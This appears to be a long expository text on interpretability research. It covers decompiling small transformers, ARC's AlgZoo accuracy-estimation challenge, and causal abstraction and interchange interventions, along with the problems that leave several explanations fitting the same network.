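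Another program checks brackets nested up to four deep. Attention computes averages, so the network knows what share of the tokens are opening brackets but not how many there are. It solves this with the start marker, which appears exactly once. Another opening bracket is allowed if

share of opening brackets − share of closing brackets < 4 × share of start markers

After the start marker and "(", the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The difference is 1/4, which is less than 1, so the network may open another bracket. The comparison works for inputs of any length because a longer input reduces all three shares by the same factor.

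### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected to find short programs only in networks that still worked on the longer inputs. For each task, they tried to decompile the network that performed best on long inputs.

| Type of task | Works on longer inputs | Does not |
|---|---|---|
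| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |
| Formal languages (sets of strings defined by rules) | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |

The three algorithmic failures were binary addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones.

The pattern was less consistent when they trained ten networks with different random seeds for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. Of these 80 networks, 56 worked on longer inputs and 56 could be decompiled, but the two groups were not identical. On one copying task, all ten networks worked on longer inputs but only seven could be decompiled, and decompiling those seven gave four different programs. On a task with three interleaved lists, two networks could be decompiled although none worked on the longest inputs.

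Huang and colleagues regard a failure to decompile as information about the network, not as a fault in the method. This is only partly convincing. Among the formal languages whose networks worked on longer inputs, decompilation failed for five, each time because no linear map could replace the rescaling. One of the five was the language of brackets nested up to three deep. The networks for depths of two, four and twelve all decompiled into variants of the same counting program, so the network for depth three probably counts brackets too and the method failed to recover the program.

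A further test gives better evidence that some networks have no short program. Six networks were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but poor on inputs of more than 100. To check whether these networks had a simple program for short inputs and became erratic only on long ones, Huang and colleagues compared program and network on just the shorter inputs. They could then decompile three of the six. For the other three, agreement was still close to zero even after they made the rescaling linear. A network can therefore give correct answers throughout its training range without a program that this method can find. Casper's transformer may be a similar case, but his task did not include longer inputs that could have revealed it.

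### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

A much stricter standard comes from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, trained them on four kinds of algorithmic task. The collection includes both transformers and recurrent networks, but ARC has spent most of its effort on one task, finding the position of the second-largest number in a list, and all the networks for this task are recurrent. They read one number x at a time and update a hidden state h:

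new h = ReLU(Wh + ux)

where W is a matrix and u a vector of learned weights. After the last number, another matrix turns h into one logit for each position.

| Hidden neurons | Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less fully understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | not fully understood |

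ARC considers a network explained when one can work out its accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. This resembles the accuracy proofs for group multiplication, but ARC asks for a good estimate instead of a guaranteed bound.

The smallest network has a complete explanation. It finds the position of the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version by hand, whose two neurons end up with the values ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b) for a list (a, b). For (3, 5) they are 2 and 0, so the network chooses the first position. The trained network does almost the same, but for some inputs it multiplies a and b by amounts that differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes when a and b are nearly equal. From this difference, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Finding the rate by running the network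 would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

ARC also counts, in bits, how much of the explanation looks like coincidence. Checking that a weight is positive counts as one bit, because it could as easily have been negative. Checking that two numbers agree to 1 part in 2,048 counts as about 11. The whole explanation comes to about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is roughly how much training had to select for, so on this measure nothing important remains unexplained.

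This analysis checked each region of inputs separately. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so the same approach would not work for the 432-parameter network. There, ARC looked for features in the individual neurons. Two of the neurons, numbers 2 and 4, together keep track of the largest number so far:

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | Sum |
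|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Neuron 2 holds the maximum of the numbers before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. Three more neurons use these two values to each compute a maximum that leaves out at most one recent number, and subtract the latest number from it.

The second-largest number in a list can be found by leaving out each number in turn, taking the maximum of the rest, and then taking the smallest of those maxima. For 3, 5 and 4, the maxima are 5, 4 and 5, so the answer is 4. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy, which is better than the trained network. But the hand-built network needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't use exactly the same design.

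The analysis covered only five of the trained network's 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have many more strong connections than these five. The formulas for the five are only approximate, and their errors grow as the neurons become more complicated. ARC found clear features, each in a single neuron, but could not use them to estimate the network's accuracy well.

### Matching random sampling

The obvious way to measure the accuracy of the 432-parameter network is to run it on random lists. With 1,000 lists, the result is typically within about 0.7 percentage points of the true accuracy, and with 10,000 lists it is within about 0.2. ARC has challenged other researchers to find an equally accurate method that analyses the weights and uses the same amount of computation. To rule out lucky guesses, the method should also work on average for many copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

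ARC roughly matched sampling for the 32-parameter network by using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of regions. It has not done this for the 432-parameter network, and it would consider it a major breakthrough to do so for most of its larger models. ARC has also set up a public contest on estimation from weights, using MLPs with random weights.

Someone might understand a network well without being able to calculate its accuracy, which is a single number. ARC, for example, learned something real about the five neurons. But requiring this calculation makes it hard to overlook the parts of a network that nobody has explained, because they also affect the accuracy.

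### What it means to recover the answer

| Test | Known beforehand | What researchers had to find | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper's transformer | Program behind the labels | That program | An explanation of the network, but not the program |
| InterpBench | Components in the circuit | Those components | ACDC did best overall |
| Decompiling | Task | Short program that agrees with the network on 90% of inputs | 17 of 22 tasks whose networks work on longer inputs |
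| AlgZoo | Task and measured accuracy | Estimate of accuracy from the weights, as good as sampling | 32 parameters |

Success on one of these tests doesn't imply success on another. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained Casper's transformer but didn't recover his program. The person who used the hint did recover the rule for the image network, but without explaining the network itself.

The last two tests also differ more than they appear to, because a short program can describe the main algorithm correctly and still fail ARC's test. A program that agrees with a network on 90% of inputs could still give an accuracy estimate that is off by up to 10 percentage points, whereas running the 432-parameter network on 100 lists would typically give an error of about 2 percentage points.

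Conversely, a method could pass ARC's test without producing anything a person can read. ARC wants an automatic procedure that makes such estimates for much larger networks, and it says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for this.

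## Whether the evidence singles out one algorithm

The tests in the last section relied on something researchers already knew. For most trained networks, nobody knows the algorithm, so researchers need another way to judge a proposed one. A common choice is causal abstraction. Barez and colleagues explain that, under this approach, an algorithm correctly describes a network if intervening on the algorithm has the same effects as intervening on the corresponding parts of the network.

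Passing this test is good evidence for an algorithm only if other algorithms would fail it. Other algorithms often pass too, especially when researchers can match an algorithm's variables to the network however they like.

### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It could compute s = a + b and then s + c, or t = b + c and then a + t. Both algorithms always give the same answer, so running the network normally can't distinguish them, but swapping an intermediate value between inputs can. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace its intermediate value with the one from (4, 5, 1), the first algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12 and the second outputs 1 + 6 = 7.

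| Intermediate value | For (1, 2, 3) | For (4, 5, 1) | Output for (1, 2, 3) after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = a + b | 3 | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| t = b + c | 5 | 6 | 1 + 6 = 7 |

To test the first algorithm, a researcher chooses the part of a layer that supposedly holds s, copies its activation from the run on (4, 5, 1) into the run on (1, 2, 3), and checks whether the network outputs 12. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy. (Unlike causal scrubbing, this method makes swaps that are meant to change the output.)

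If the layer holds only s and c, the first algorithm passes and the second fails, because the layer no longer contains b separately. But suppose the layer holds all three numbers, h = (a, b, c), and the next layer adds them in one step. Swapping the component of h along the direction (1, 1, 0) changes (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 3), and the network outputs 12. Swapping the component along (0, 1, 1) instead changes (1, 2, 3) to (1, 2.5, 3.5), and the network outputs 7. Both algorithms pass every such test, although the network doesn't add the numbers in either order.

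A variable may be spread over many neurons, as s is here. Researchers therefore apply an invertible function, the alignment map, to the activation, swap some of the coordinates, and apply the inverse function. In distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, gradient descent adjusts the map until the swaps produce the outputs expected under the algorithm. The map is normally a rotation, so the search is for variables in linear subspaces.

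### When the map can be any function

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always give different activations.
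3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are mild. The second fails for a layer that holds only s and c, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activation. But Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy this condition.

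The proof constructs a map that already contains the algorithm, which is the only reason the network gives the right output after every swap. Every input has its own activation, so the map can identify the input and look up the value of any variable. After a swap, the coordinates come from two different inputs. If no real input gives this combination, the inverse map can send it to any unused activation that makes the network output the required answer, such as 12 in the example. There are always enough of these activations, because the possible swaps are countable and the activations that lead to a given answer are uncountable.

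The theorem guarantees that such a map exists but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained small invertible neural networks as nonlinear maps and compared them with rotations.

The first task gives a network four short lists of numbers. The answer is yes if the first two lists match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One candidate algorithm has a variable for each comparison, and another has a variable for only the first. Swap accuracy with rotations fell substantially in the third layer of the trained network, which suggests that later layers no longer hold these variables in an accessible form. Swap accuracy with nonlinear maps was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% for the two-comparison algorithm even in an untrained network.

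Accuracy for a third algorithm, which copies the first list into a variable, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, no better than guessing. The nonlinear map was probably too small to learn what the proof requires. When trained on 1,000 examples, it was over 99% accurate on them, but with 1.28 million its accuracy didn't exceed 55%.

The second task was to complete a sentence with the correct name from a choice of two. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should predict "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned the task. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained versions of all four, a result the theorem doesn't cover because it applies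 only to models that solve the task.

The test sentences were new to the map but reused names from its training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the nonlinear map still matched the algorithm perfectly, and a rotation still did reasonably well. The earlier success on the untrained model therefore probably depended on memorised names, which a test on new sentences alone would not have revealed.

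### Why the search depends on linearity

The proof doesn't work if the map must be a rotation, because a rotation can't look up inputs or choose a suitable activation for each swap. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, even before the model could do the task. With rotations, accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. Success with a rotation therefore provides information about the network that success with an unrestricted map may not.

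But restricting the map to rotations assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. The weak linear representation hypothesis doesn't justify this assumption for any particular variable, because it doesn't specify which features are linear. If a search for s with rotations fails, the network may not compute s, or it may store s nonlinearly. The strong hypothesis would rule out nonlinear storage, but the weak one allows it. For example, linear interventions missed the onion representation in small recurrent networks.

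Circular features, such as the days of the week, are less of a problem, because a rotation can isolate a plane as easily as a line. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. This is a weak reason to assume linearity in such models, because most searches used linear maps and could not have found a nonlinear variable.

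The success of rotations doesn't single out one algorithm either. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take their results on the 410-million-parameter model as support for linear representations, but said they could not justify this formally. The rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may also have learned part of the task themselves.

*Parasite Features* (2026) argues that even a linear map can connect directions that have no causal relation in the network. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 when a feature is present and 0 otherwise, but no later layer reads it. The second entry can change the output, but it is 0 for every real input. Copying the component along the direction (1, 1) from an input with the feature to one without it changes the latter's activation from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The second entry is now nonzero and may change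 the output, as if the network normally used this direction to carry the feature.

In 2024, Makelov and colleagues called such cases interpretability illusions. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using normally inactive directions in an intervention isn't necessarily a problem, since the explanation can still help predict and control the network. This reply is reasonable if the goal is control, but it doesn't answer the objection if the goal is to find out how the network normally computes its answer.

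A "linear" map can also mean either a rotation or any invertible matrix, and the choice can determine whether an algorithm passes. For example, a strange algorithm for the three-number sum first computes v = a + b + 100c and then subtracts 99c. With a rotation, swapping along the direction that encodes v changes the output by only about 1% of the required amount, so the algorithm fails. But if any invertible matrix is allowed, one can use the coordinates (v, b, c) and swap the first, and the algorithm passes every test. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that some neuroscientists have criticised arbitrary linear maps between brains and models as too permissive, while others find linear maps too restrictive.

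### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations pass the standard tests when researchers can check nearly all of them. They call a method identifiable if only one explanation can meet its criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, for example:

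- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers first searched all the possible circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate consistent with the neurons before it. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, or about 45,500 across all 85 circuits.

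Suppose a neuron's value is A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1. Its value is then 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four possible inputs. A researcher who counts values above 0.5 as "on" gets an OR gate, and one who counts values above 1.5 as "on" gets an AND gate. Both readings fit the neuron's behaviour, but they lead to different accounts of what the next layer does.

The opposite approach is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to the neurons so that every swap gave the predicted output, including matches for both algorithms.

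They repeated the experiment with other logic gates and hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of explanations rose steeply as the layers grew.

| Approach | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Find circuits, then interpret them | 38 | 910,000 |
| Choose an algorithm, then match it | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians leave out networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the second approach, and none had exactly one interpretation in the first. The number of explanations fell as networks had to compute more gates at once, up to about four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

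The totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, and many of the circuits may differ by only a connection or two. The tests are also weak, because two binary inputs have only four combinations (apart from added noise), which allow only 16 swaps of one variable. Researchers tested the modular addition networks more strictly, on thousands of inputs and against a formula for the logits. Still, two different algorithms passed every swap in the same network, so a perfect score doesn't show that an algorithm is the only one that fits.

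### Simplified models and new inputs

An explanation that matches a network on all the available data may still fail on other data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. Their accuracy was perfect on familiar patterns of opening and closing, almost perfect on new patterns, and about 75% on deeper nesting.

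The models seemed to use a method a person might write. The first layer works out how deep each bracket is, and the second uses the depth to find the latest bracket that is still open. To study the second step, Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's queries and keys by keeping only the directions along which they varied most. When they kept just four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. The two often disagreed on new patterns, where the original still did well.

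The main directions captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. This was enough for familiar patterns, but the original model also relied on finer distinctions. An eight-dimensional version explained some of the original model's mistakes at familiar depths, but it failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded.

A different simplification made the opposite error. Friedman and colleagues replaced the second layer's attention with a rule that puts all weight on the highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on familiar and new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so it would overestimate the original's accuracy there.

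Larger models trained to complete Java code showed a similar gap. Simplified versions matched the original models less well on other programming languages than on Java, especially when the next character belonged to a word that had appeared earlier. Simplifying one head, which seemed to be an induction head, reduced agreement on these characters to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. There was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java code.

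Researchers can't check every possible input for brackets or code the way they did for modular addition, so the choice of test data matters much more.

The match with a method a person might write is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) studied two-layer transformers trained on the same kind of bracket sequences. All were at least 97% accurate, but their second-layer attention typically did not exactly follow the expected pattern, in which each position attends to the latest open bracket. The paper also proved that, under certain assumptions about the first layer, many other attention patterns allow perfect predictions, including uniform attention. A researcher who examined only one network's attention could therefore mistake one of many solutions for the method the task requires.

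### Ways to choose between explanations

Restricting the alignment map is the most direct reply to Sutter and colleagues. They recommend linear maps when there is some reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, they think researchers must weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do so. Researchers had already faced the same problem with powerful probes.

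Another restriction is to require a separate group of neurons or coordinates for each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match between an algorithm and a network survives any one-to-one rewriting of the network's variables. A match therefore doesn't by itself show where the network holds each variable. Separate groups do show this, but only relative to the coordinates the researcher chose.

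Testing on new inputs is easier to justify because it doesn't assume anything about how the network stores its variables. It revealed the memorised names in Sutter and colleagues' experiment and the missing distinctions in Friedman and colleagues' simplified models. But the new inputs have to differ in a relevant way. The rule that attends to one position worked on new bracket patterns and failed only on deeper nesting. Testing on new inputs also can't distinguish two explanations that agree on every input, such as the two orders of addition in the network that adds three numbers at once.

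Some preference for shorter explanations seems unavoidable. Sun and Toneva note that every circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself, but not a very useful one. One could also count the length of the alignment map as part of the explanation. This would help with untrained models, which needed complex maps, whereas maps with one or two layers became enough as the 410-million-parameter model learned the name task. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation even in their tiny networks. They ask whether one should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more node.

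They suggest stricter criteria instead. An explanation would have to account for all the network's states, not just the ones it mentions, and show that any component it leaves out has no causal effect. They also recommend testing an explanation in several independent ways. *Position* (2026) argues that papers should at least state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, activation patching assumes that the patch doesn't activate a normally inactive pathway, and causal abstraction assumes that the network still matches the algorithm during an intervention.

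One can also accept several explanations if they are equally good for prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The two orders of addition are a similar case, so one can accept both. The same is not true of the Clock and the Pizza, which predict different logits for the same correct answer. Explanations that are equally good on one set of inputs may also not be equally good on another. For example, the rule that attends to a single position explains the bracket models well up to ten levels of nesting but is misleading beyond that.
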